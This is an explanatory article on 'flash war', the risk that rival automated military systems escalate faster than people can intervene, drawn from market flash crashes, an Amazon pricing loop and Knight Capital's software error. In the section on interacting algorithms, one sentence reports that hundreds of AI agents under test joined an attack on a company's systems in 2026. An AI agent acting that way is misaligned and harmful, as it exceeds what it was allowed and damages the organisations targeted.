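# Flash war: what market crashes teach about fast automated escalation, and the case for built-in delay in military AI

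## What a flash war is, and the terms the debate uses

A flash war is a conflict that starts or escalates through automated systems reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. The name comes from "flash crash", a very fast, deep fall in market prices that automated trading drives or amplifies and that largely reverses soon afterwards. In the best-known flash crash, on 6 May 2010, American share indices lost nearly a tenth of their value within minutes. Armed forces are automating more of their work, from shooting down missiles to defending computer networks. Since the mid-2010s, officers, researchers and campaigners have asked whether the systems of two rival states could trigger each other as the trading programs did.

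The definition requires automated systems on at least two sides and a feedback loop between them, in which each side's output becomes the other's input. For example, one side's system detects an evasive manoeuvre as preparation for an attack and responds, the other side's system detects that response as an attack, and the exchange continues. The loop must also move faster than the people in charge can react. It can begin in peacetime, in a crisis, or during a war, where it escalates the fighting to a level that neither government chose.

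### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "flash war" had appeared in print by April 2015, in Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*. Alexander Velez-Green, then a research intern at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington policy institute, wrote the article as governments were about to meet in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had defined these in 2012 as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Velez-Green compared a price war between two booksellers' algorithms, a false Soviet missile warning in 1983, and the flash crash. He argued that autonomous weapons that interact could turn a single engagement into a flash war, and his main example was two countries whose cyber defences automatically counter-attack each other. He proposed keeping a person in the decision as a "human circuit breaker",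 after the market rule that automatically halts trading when prices move past a threshold. He also thought autonomous weapons had great potential to promote stability, and he asked militaries to weigh the dangers of each system before deploying it.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, developed the comparison in CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He pointed out that competitors do not share their algorithms, so nobody can test in advance how two rival systems will interact. He also identified the comparison's main weakness, which is that outside regulators can halt trading on stock exchanges, while in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'".

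A year later, Altmann and Sauer (2017) gave an academic account of the same danger in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, without using the words "flash war". They describe two hostile states deploying swarms of armed drones close together, with software that must react to signs of attack within a split second. Glare from the sun, an unexpected movement or a simple malfunction could trigger an exchange that nobody had been able to rehearse. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a scholar of international relations, placed this danger within the Cold War theory of stability, whereas earlier writers had treated it mostly as a problem of engineering safety.

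The phrase "flash war" reached a wider public in 2018. Scharre used it as the title of one part of *Army of None* (2018), with chapters on an arms race in speed and on autonomy in cyberspace. His Foreign Policy article *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) restates the argument briefly. Regulators contain flash crashes by taking a stock offline when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no similar mechanism.

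### What a flash war is not

In two of Velez-Green's three episodes, those involving the booksellers' algorithms and the trading programs, automated systems went wrong by reacting to each other. In the third, the Soviet warning system went wrong without any American system taking part. Both kinds of failure are dangerous, but only the first resembles a flash war, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

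CNAS gives a military example of a single system failing. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, nine days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people in total. No enemy machine fired back, and the operators regained control of the batteries. Scharre calls the extreme form of this failure a "runaway gun" and covers it in a separate part of his book from flash war. A runaway weapon could do great damage, especially if every copy of its software had the same fault, but it stops when someone disables it or it runs out of ammunition. In a flash war, each side's fire gives the other a new reason to shoot, so switching off one side's weapons might not end the exchange.

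A malfunction can start a flash war. In Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, imagines a war that begins with a sensor glitch in one Russian tank. The glitch leads to the destruction of an airliner, and the responses of other machines on both sides turn the incident into a war. But a flash war can also start without a malfunction. The booksellers' programs each did what their owners had set them to do, and together they pushed the price of a biology textbook above $23 million.

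A deliberate war fought at high speed is different from a flash war. If a government launches thousands of drones in a surprise attack and wins within the hour, the war was fast, but its leaders chose it. Altmann and Sauer distinguish this danger from unwanted escalation. They expect autonomous swarms to make premeditated attack more tempting, because the attacker risks no soldiers, the drones are cheap, and a defender struggles to stop an attack from many directions at once. The distinction matters for policy because engineered latency, which is delay put into a system on purpose, may give people time to stop a war they do not want but does little to stop leaders who intend to fight.

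Speed also explains why writers sometimes confuse a flash war with the "battlefield singularity", a term from Chinese military academics for the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decision-making. Some call the same condition "hyperwar". Both terms describe how a whole war might be fought, including one that both sides entered knowingly, whereas a flash war is a particular chain of events that could occur in one part of an otherwise slow confrontation.

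One early use of the phrase is a borderline case. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three serving American officers, open an article for the military journal *PRISM* with a fictional history in which the leaders of the United States and China authorise a limited nuclear exchange in May 2024. Nobody is sure what caused this "flash war", but the historians in the story are confident that neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons. Leaders who authorise a strike have intervened at least once, so on a strict reading the case does not qualify. But leaders may formally make the decision while relying on a decision-support system, software that gathers information and recommends actions, for both their understanding of the situation and their options. If such systems have already driven the two sides to the brink, and leaders have no usable time to check what they are being shown, their authorisation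 changes little. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not rule out a war that began this way.

### The market terms

A modern exchange keeps an order book for each share or contract, a list of the standing offers to buy and sell with the price and quantity of each. A trade happens when someone accepts an offer on the list. Liquidity is how easily a trader can buy or sell a large quantity without moving the price much, and it depends on how many offers in the book are close to the current price.

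Suppose the best offers to buy a share are for 100 shares at $10.00, 200 at $9.99 and 300 at $9.95. A seller who must sell 600 shares at once accepts all three, and the price falls by half a percent. If the traders who made the second and third offers withdraw them just before the sale, and the next best offer is $8.00, the same sale lowers the price by a fifth, although nothing about the company has changed.

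Many of the offers in the book come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the small gap between the two prices. They supply liquidity while trading is calm, but many can stop when it becomes risky for them. High-frequency trading firms, some of which are market makers, run automated programs that buy and sell within milliseconds to profit from momentary price changes. A person can set such a program's limits beforehand and switch it off afterwards, but cannot approve each trade.

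### People and machines in the chain of command

Military writers describe a person's role in an automated system by reference to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop supervises a system that acts unless stopped. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, tracks the incoming round and aims the gun by itself, but an operator verifies each target before the gun fires. CNAS counted at least 30 countries with comparable defences that can also run with a human on the loop, for attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each shot.

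The difference between supervising a weapon and merely watching it is a matter of degree. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classes some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because it considers the supervision too limited to count. That judgement depends on decision time, the time between a warning or recommendation and the last moment at which a person can still change the response. Altmann and Sauer note that in the Cold War, bombers and cruise missiles took several hours to arrive and ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes, which left time to recheck a doubtful alarm. If two drone swarms faced each other at close range, decision time could fall to seconds.

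People can also have time to act but not enough to understand what is happening. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the first failures and the automatic safety responses took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find one wrongly closed valve, and two hours and 20 minutes to find another that had stuck open. They had instruments, training and the authority to act throughout. Sharkey suggests that people need at least a minute of thought to avoid overlooking contradictory evidence, but he cites a century of psychology in general rather than a particular experiment, so the number is best taken as a rough guess.

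More time helps only if people use it to check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. When the Patriot battery misidentified the Tornado as a missile in 2003, a human operator had to approve the shot, and did. Army researchers later described the habit behind such approvals as an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Part of the cause is that automation moves operators from controlling a process to monitoring it, and people are poor at catching rare errors when they are only watching, according to an essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website. Operators can therefore follow a rule that requires human approval without preventing any errors.

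### Crisis stability and inadvertent escalation

Crisis stability is a situation in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears attack. The idea dates from the nuclear confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in a 1985 report quoted by Altmann and Sauer, called weapons destabilising if they added significant incentives to attack in a crisis, particularly before there was time to collect reliable information and weigh the options. Missiles with several independently aimed warheads were the standard example. They made each side more afraid of suffering a first strike, which increased the pressure to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrived.

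Autonomous swarms could recreate that pressure in much less time. A commander who expects to lose a swarm within seconds of an attack has a reason to let it fire at the first sign of one. This is a form of pre-delegation, which means giving subordinates or machines the authority to use force in advance. If commanders on both sides reason this way, together they create the feedback loop. Crisis instability is still distinct from flash war, because leaders who fear losing their forces may also strike first after careful thought.

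Inadvertent escalation happens when people do something without expecting it to be escalatory. The Forge cites a case from 2019, when Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, apparently believing that destroying an unmanned aircraft would not raise the stakes much. That account of Iranian thinking is an outside analyst's inference. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but had time to change his mind, and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. The case differs from accidental escalation because the Guards meant to fire, but seem to have misjudged how Washington would see it. Software carries the same risk when its designers programme a response that they consider proportionate but the other side finds provocative.

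### Who writes about it, and on what evidence

The literature comes from groups that ask different questions. Serving officers such as Price and colleagues ask how a commander could lose control of events without ever handing authority to a machine. Academics ask how automation affects stability between states. Johnson argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that its main effect is to make existing advanced weapons more destabilising by speeding up war and shortening the time for decisions. Policy institutes tend to ask what a defence ministry should do. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis* (2020), for example, urges policymakers to consider whether the military benefits justify the danger of escalation between the United States and Russia. In the United Nations, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have debated what human control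 the law should require. Campaigners such as Sharkey and Human Rights Watch ask how to get a ban. Military writers also borrow findings from financial regulators, who do not write about war but investigate why markets fail and how to halt them in time.

No known conflict fits the definition of a flash war. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Scharre still discussed it as a question about the future. He expected the wider shift to machine-speed combat to take decades, with cyberwarfare moving fastest. He said automated missile defences have existed since at least the 1980s, but armed forces have seldom used their automatic modes in combat, so there is little record even of these systems working alone. The debate therefore relies on analogy, near misses and simulation. Markets provide real cases of competing algorithms escalating together, but under rules and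 incentives unlike those of war. The military near misses involve real weapons and warning systems, but in the best-known ones, including the false alarm of 1983, the error came from only one side's machines. Wargames and computer experiments can test two sides' systems against each other, but their designers decide what counts as a provocation and how each side may respond.

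## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010, step by step

The flash crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. A future is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. Investors use E-minis to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall in shares they own. The contract trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Each one is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 on the day of the crash.

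The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. The most detailed academic study is *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, published in the Journal of Finance in 2017. It uses the exchange's confidential record of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, including which account was on each side. The two studies are not independent, because the regulators' staff relied partly on an early version of the academic paper to explain what happened in the futures market, and all four researchers behind that paper had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

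### A nervous afternoon

Share prices were already falling before the crash. By 2:00 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down 161 points, or about 1.5 percent. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told a Senate committee two weeks later that investors were worried about Greece's finances, the British election and an upcoming US jobs report. Prices were moving more than usual and the order book was thinning.

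At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. It owned shares and wanted to protect itself in case they fell further, since sellers of futures gain when the index drops. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, later defended the sale as a legitimate way to protect part of a $75 billion portfolio. The sale produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year.

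### How the sell program set its pace

The company used a program to split the order into small pieces. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. It had no minimum price and no minimum time to finish.

Traders tie their sales to volume because heavy trading usually means many buyers are present. But volume also includes trades in which one automated firm buys a contract and sells it to another a moment later. These trades raise volume without adding buyers who want to keep the contract.

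Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20,000 contracts are traded in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. Investors who intend to keep their contracts buy 1,500 of them, and automated intermediaries buy the other 300. The intermediaries then trade faster among themselves, and total volume rises to 40,000 and then 60,000 contracts a minute, while those investors still want only 1,500 a minute.

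| Minute | Volume in the previous minute | Program sells (9 percent) | Long-term investors buy | Total left with intermediaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 1,800 | 1,500 | 300 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 3,600 | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 60,000 | 5,400 | 1,500 | 6,300 |

The program has tripled its sales although demand has not changed. The last column matters because Kirilenko and colleagues found that the real intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts in total on any of the four days. The intermediaries in the example reach that limit in the third minute, and then they must sell to someone else or stop buying.

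The program's own sales also counted towards the volume it measured, but those sales alone could not have kept it selling. Because it was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, each contract it sold would have had to change hands just over 11 times within a minute for it to sell another in the next, so most of the volume had to come from other traders.

The real program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Each minute it sold an average of 2,700, worth nearly $150 million. If it kept to its target of 9 percent of trading volume, the whole market traded about 390,000 contracts in those 13 minutes.

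### Who bought the contracts

The first buyers were high-frequency traders, slower market makers, long-term investors and arbitrageurs. Arbitrageurs profit when the same thing has two prices. They bought E-minis, which had become cheap, and at the same moment sold shares in S&P 500 companies or units of SPY, a fund that holds those shares and itself trades on the stock exchanges. These trades relieved the futures market but moved the selling into the stock market. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that the disruption was widespread within minutes of the arbitrageurs' move to other venues.

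The high-frequency traders also bought, but only briefly. Kirilenko and colleagues classified 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the contract as high-frequency traders. These accounts made up about 34 percent of trading volume on the three days before the crash. Their share fell to about 29 percent on 6 May, but total volume had more than doubled, so they were trading more contracts. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts at once.

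These firms traded heavily but held few contracts, so they had to sell almost as fast as they bought, often to other firms doing the same. The regulators' staff compared this to a game of hot potato. The same small group of programs kept passing contracts around, and each trade added to the volume that the sell program used to set its next sales.

Shortly before 2:45:28 p.m., the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had built up, accepting whatever offers to buy were in the order book. The price fell sharply as they sold. The slower market makers, who held at most 1,500 contracts, kept theirs until later.

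Neither group was large enough to absorb the selling. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. Arbitrageurs and similar traders bought most of the difference. By 2:45:28 the standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace, the sell program alone could have used up these offers in about 23 seconds.

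### The five-second pause

At that moment the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. CME had built this safeguard, called Stop Logic, to prevent chain reactions among stop orders. A stop order is an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. When few buy orders are waiting, one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Before carrying out a chain of these orders, the system checked its likely effect and halted trading if it would move the price by more than six index points, roughly half a percent.

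During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. The exchange then ran the same kind of auction it used to open each trading day. An auction matches the waiting orders at a common price, so a seller cannot push the price down through a nearly empty list of buy orders, as can happen in continuous trading. Ordinary trading resumed at 2:45:33 p.m. The price steadied and soon began to rise, and SPY followed.

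Advocates of built-in delay rely on this sequence more than on any other part of the crash, and the timing supports them. CME Group said the pause let traders supply "much needed liquidity" and that this led to the rally. The company had designed the safeguard and was defending its own market, so its word is weak evidence. But its explanation is plausible, because the pause interrupted the chain of stop orders and gave buyers a few seconds to place bids without the price immediately falling past them.

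The pause could not have slowed the sell program much. The program measured volume over a full minute, so five seconds without trading would have lowered that measure by about a twelfth if trading was otherwise steady. It still had some 40,000 contracts to sell and kept selling them as the price rose. The market makers also began to sell what they held. Prices therefore recovered because buyers arrived in large numbers, even though much of the selling continued.

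The pause may have brought in the buyers, but the low price may have too. According to records that CME Group summarised in a letter to the SEC, the E-mini began the hour at about 1,142 points and fell as low as 1,056, a drop of 7.5 percent. Some investors who did not want to buy at 1,142 would have been glad to at 1,056. Huang and Wang had modelled this before the crash. In their model, as Kirilenko and colleagues describe it, market makers keep too little capacity for a sudden rush of selling because it is expensive to be always ready to buy. Buyers then appear only once the price has fallen far enough to compensate them for the risk. On this view the E-mini would have recovered without a pause, perhaps from a lower price. The high-frequency traders had also finished their burst of selling by the time of the pause.

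Nobody can tell from this one event how much of the recovery the five-second pause caused. The event also doesn't show what happens when people have time to think, because five seconds is enough for a program to recalculate, or for a trader who is already watching to enter an order, but hardly enough for anyone to find out why prices are falling. If the pause worked, it did so mainly by stopping all the traders in one market at once and restarting them with an auction.

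### Trades at a penny

The stock exchanges had no equivalent pause for individual shares, and their worst disorder came after the futures market had begun to recover. Many trading firms' systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and staff then had to decide whether the prices were real and whether it was safe to continue. Some firms resumed trading on less generous terms, and others withdrew altogether.

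These pauses were delays too, but they made matters worse because each firm stopped separately while the exchanges stayed open. People who still wanted to sell found fewer and fewer buyers. Many of them were private investors whose stop orders had turned into orders to sell immediately as prices fell. In Chicago, the halt applied to everyone, so nobody could sell while buyers were scarce.

Some of the remaining offers were never meant to result in a trade. Stock exchanges required certain market makers to offer to buy and sell at all times, and a firm that did not want to trade could comply by offering to pay one cent, which traders call a stub quote. Once the genuine offers were gone, the exchanges' computers matched sell orders with stub quotes, and shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, briefly traded at one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300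 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level.

After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator agreed to cancel those trades. They chose the 60 percent threshold only once they knew what had happened, and an investor who had sold at 59 percent below the earlier price had no remedy. Cancellation also penalised some of the buyers who had helped, because a trader who bought a share at a very low price and quickly sold it on could lose the purchase and still have to deliver the share. Anyone who foresaw this had a reason to stay out of the market when buyers were most needed. The futures exchange had avoided much of the problem by publishing in advance a range of prices within which it would not cancel trades, and by halting trading before prices left that range. CME Group recommended afterwards that the stock market abolish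 stub quotes and adopt uniform cancellation rules.

### Five minutes, ten minutes or 36

Writers give different lengths for the crash because they choose different start and end times. The shortest figure, about five minutes, covers only the steepest fall, from 2:41 p.m. to the pause at 2:45:28, when the broad market lost 5 or 6 percent. The larger figure of nearly 10 percent, which often appears beside it, is measured from the day's opening prices to the low, so it includes losses from earlier in the day.

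The fall and most of the rebound took roughly ten minutes. According to WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash*, a 2016 trade-press column, the crash started at 2:41 and the market had largely recovered by 2:50. The longest figure, 36 minutes, runs from the start of the sell program at 2:32 to 3:08, when the E-mini was almost back to its pre-drop level and most shares were again trading at sensible prices.

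After starting the program, the fund company's staff had 13 minutes to switch it off before the pause. Someone who noticed the danger only when prices began to plunge had less than five minutes to intervene.

The "trillion dollars" that the crash is often said to have wiped out is a fall in total market value. It is calculated by multiplying the fall in each company's share price by all of that company's shares, including the great majority that nobody sold that afternoon, and adding up the results. If American shares were worth about $15 trillion altogether, a fall of 6 or 7 percent would come to about $1 trillion. Most of that value returned within half an hour. People who sold near the bottom had lasting losses, and the people who bought from them gained the same amount. For example, someone who sold one E-mini at 1,056 points received $2,850 less than someone who waited until the end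 of the hour, when it stood at about 1,113.

### The dispute over cause

The regulators' staff described a chain of events: a nervous market, a very large sale by a badly designed program, high-frequency traders who passed contracts among themselves, and arbitrageurs who spread the selling to shares. Chilton said "there was no one culprit". Press accounts still tended to focus on the fund company. CME Group, which ran the exchange the company had used, objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million traded that day, and less than 9 percent of trading while the program was running.

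These numbers are correct, but they don't rule out the program as a cause of the crash. A sale that always stays below 9 percent of volume will look small relative to volume no matter how large the sale becomes, and much of that volume came from intermediaries who held contracts only for moments. The program's 75,000 contracts were more than 12 times the 6,000 that the intermediaries were willing to hold.

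Nanex, a company that sells market data, raised a more technical objection. It argued that the program only posted offers to sell and waited for buyers to accept them. If so, other traders must have done the selling that knocked the price down. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two finance scholars who studied the program's trades, found that only about half of its orders waited for buyers. The other half sold immediately at the best price available. The program therefore pushed the price down directly with some of its sales, though less than its size alone suggests.

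In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen also offer a different explanation of why the fall was so deep. American investors can trade the same share on many exchanges, and they can trade the S&P 500 through either the E-mini or SPY. Arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller to buyers in all these markets by buying in the seller's market and reselling in the others. If they stop, the seller can reach only the buyers in one market. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, a short summary of the research, reports that this connection weakened seconds before the steepest fall. Prices that are usually almost equal moved unusually far apart, both between the E-mini and SPY and between exchanges for the 31 shares that crashed most heavily. According to an article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, the shares whose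 prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

This and the official account, in which arbitrage spread the crash, can both be true at different times. Arbitrageurs could have carried the selling from futures into shares for most of the 13 minutes, then pulled back just before the plunge, leaving the remaining sellers in each market on their own. The order of events fits this reading but does not prove that the loss of arbitrage caused the fall, because whatever was frightening traders could have driven away the arbitrageurs and the ordinary buyers together. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

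In April 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that other traders misread supply or demand. His program placed large sell orders slightly above the current price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they were unlikely to trade. The CFTC alleged that these orders contributed to the imbalance in the order book on the day of the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016.

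Sarao's plea established that he had manipulated the market, not that he had caused the crash. His large false sell orders could well have discouraged buyers on an afternoon when there were already too few, but he used the same method on many other days without the market collapsing. The fund company's sale, by comparison, was real and the largest of the year. Sarao is best seen as one of the people who may have weakened an already fragile market.

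### Did high-frequency traders cause it?

In a survey at the time, more than 80 percent of American retail financial advisers blamed the crash on too much reliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading, according to slides by Kirilenko and colleagues. Whether high-frequency traders started the crash and whether they deepened it are separate questions.

The trading records show fairly clearly that the selling pressure came from long-term investors, above all the fund company. High-frequency traders at first bought some of what these investors sold, but they could not have bought all of it, and they had no obligation to do so in the E-mini market.

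Kirilenko and colleagues changed their description of these firms' role in the crash over the years. In a May 2011 draft, they concluded that the firms had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by their response to the selling. By May 2014, they were writing that the firms had "contributed to it by demanding immediacy ahead of other market participants". In the abstract of the published version, they say only that the firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell.

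The high-frequency traders' programs were dangerous while working as they did every day, though some readers have taken that last finding to clear them of blame. On the three ordinary days before the crash, when high-frequency traders were buying, the price tended to rise in the following second and stay higher for at least 20 seconds. They were quick to take the last few contracts on offer at one price just before it moved to the next. When there are thousands of standing offers, this costs slower traders a little each time. When only 1 percent of the usual offers are left, a burst of 2,000 sales by the same kind of program can send the price down steeply. The slower market makers, unlike the high-frequency traders, did change their behaviour that afternoon.

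The records also omit cancelled orders, so Kirilenko and colleagues could see completed trades but not whether a firm withdrew its offers to buy at 2:44 p.m. Suspicion is strongest about such withdrawals. Their 16 accounts may also represent only some of the strategies called high-frequency trading, and the study covers only the futures market, not the shares that traded for a penny.

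## How algorithms that react to each other run out of control

On 6 May 2010, a huge sale, worried investors and thousands of trading accounts all affected prices within the same few minutes, so it is hard to isolate the effect the programs had on each other. In a much smaller case in April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove up the price of a book on Amazon with no outside pressure, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

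### The $23.7 million book

A researcher from Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. The next day, both new copies cost more. Eisen kept reloading the page until he had worked out the rule behind each price, as he explains in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

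Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen thought profnath wanted to have the cheapest new copy by a small margin. Bordeebook's rule puzzled him, because a seller who always charges more should get few sales. His best guess was that bordeebook did not own the book, but had a long record of good customer ratings that might attract an order anyway. It would then have to buy a copy from someone else, so it needed a price high enough to cover the cost.

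Loop gain is the factor by which a quantity grows or shrinks in one full pass round a feedback loop. One round here multiplies the price by both sellers' factors:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The price therefore rose by almost 27 percent a round and doubled about every 2.9 rounds. Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, according to a CNN report quoted in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011). When profnath was asking $1.73 million, bordeebook's rule gave a price of about $2.2 million. Ten daily rounds at this growth rate would multiply that by 10.8, to $23.7 million, which matches the peak price on 18 April.

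Neither rule looks dangerous alone. Profnath's rule always set a price below its rival's, and plenty of shops add 27 percent to what they pay for their stock. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the gain would have been about 0.997, and both prices would have drifted down, halving in roughly 200 rounds. With profnath's rule in place, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17 percent would make prices climb without limit. A seller who tested only its own program could not have discovered this, because the gain depends on both rules.

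The programs were also very simple. *Human-machine social systems* (2024), a review of how people and automated agents affect each other, points out that even unintelligent programs can produce unintended results when they are numerous and depend on each other. More capable programs can also combine in ways nobody planned. In a review, the research institute METR found that several hundred AI agents under test joined in an attack on a company's systems in July 2026 (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

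### What a delay changes

The same calculation works for any loop with a steady gain. If a quantity starts at X₀, the gain is g, and one round takes a time c, then after a time T the quantity is

X(T) = X₀ × g^(T/c)

The exponent T/c is the number of rounds completed in time T when each round takes time c. Adding a delay d to every round changes the exponent to T/(c + d), so fewer rounds fit into the same time.

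Suppose the booksellers' loop started with bordeebook asking $135, close to the price it returned to afterwards. Its price would reach $23.7 million after about 51 rounds. The table shows how long 51 rounds take at different speeds.

| Time per round | Price doubles every | From $135 to $23.7 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.9 seconds | 51 seconds |
| 1 second plus a 9-second delay | 29 seconds | 8.5 minutes |
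| 1 second plus a 59-second delay | 2.9 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 1 day | 2.9 days | 51 days |

Even a short delay makes a very large difference when people need a fixed time to react. If the sellers need a minute to notice and intervene, a loop with one-second rounds multiplies the price by about 1.6 million before they can act. With a nine-second delay added to each round, the price only quadruples in that time.

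But in every row of the table, the price still rises by 27 percent a round and reaches $23.7 million, because delay adds time between rounds without changing the gain. The real booksellers had a whole day between rounds, far more than any proposal for slowing down weapons would provide, and the price still reached the millions because neither of them was checking it.

Changing a rule can stop the growth if it brings the gain down to 1 or below. A cap can also stop it. If either program had refused to go above $1,000, the climb from $135 would have ended in the ninth round, however fast the rounds ran. Eisen noted that neither program had any such check. New information can also end the climb if it reaches someone who can override the programs. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's program soon followed with $134.97. Eisen says only that somebody had noticed, while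 The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) says that profnath had.

Bordeebook's new price was still 1.27 times profnath's. If profnath had corrected its price by hand but left its pricing rule running, the book would have cost more than $1 million again within six weeks. Fighting could likewise escalate again after a pause if both sides' systems restart with the same rules.

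Real loops seldom have a constant gain. In a market, buyers may appear once a price has fallen far enough, which lowers the gain below 1. In a military exchange, the gain could fall as weapons run out or rise as each side becomes more afraid. In the formula, delay only slows growth, but in practice it can also slow restraint. The formula is most useful for distinguishing how fast a process runs from whether it grows.

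### Knight Capital and the missing count

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of an error in its own software. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the regulator, the SEC. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

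Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function counted the shares already traded so that it could stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the count to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old function started sending orders to the exchanges and didn't stop when the customers' orders were filled, because it no longer had the count.

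The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10 percent. Other traders gained or lost depending on which side of those trades they were on.

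Knight's error could keep going without a rival's program. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. The error also seems to have grown roughly in proportion to time, rather than compounding as the book price did. It therefore resembles a runaway weapon more than a flash war, and Knight could end it by stopping one machine.

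Knight's staff had much more time than anyone had in the steepest part of the 2010 crash, but they did not understand what they were seeing. Before trading opened, an internal system had sent 97 e-mails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed the positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen lagged and did not show the limits the firm was supposed to observe. They tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the error larger.

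A cap would have worked better than more time. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average rate, the positions would have passed $2 million within the first second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

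### A false report from a trusted source

Knight's error came from inside its own system, but on 23 April 2013 hackers put false information into a source that the whole market trusted. They took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and announced two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) records that the Dow Jones index fell from 14,697 to 14,554, about 1 percent, before quickly recovering. Like the "trillion dollars" of 2010, the loss was brief and on paper. KQED (2013), a public broadcaster, cites a Reuters estimate that the fall took $136.5 billion off the value of the companies in the S&P 500.

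The evidence that machines started this sell-off by reading a false headline is weaker than writers often suggest. Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013) considered it likely that many high-speed trading firms' computers had processed the message, but unlikely that computers started the fall. A person can also read a one-line message about a bomb and sell within seconds. The article *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* warns that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the programs make the cause hard to establish. The episode is solid evidence that a false input can move a market within minutes, but it only hints at which traders were automated.

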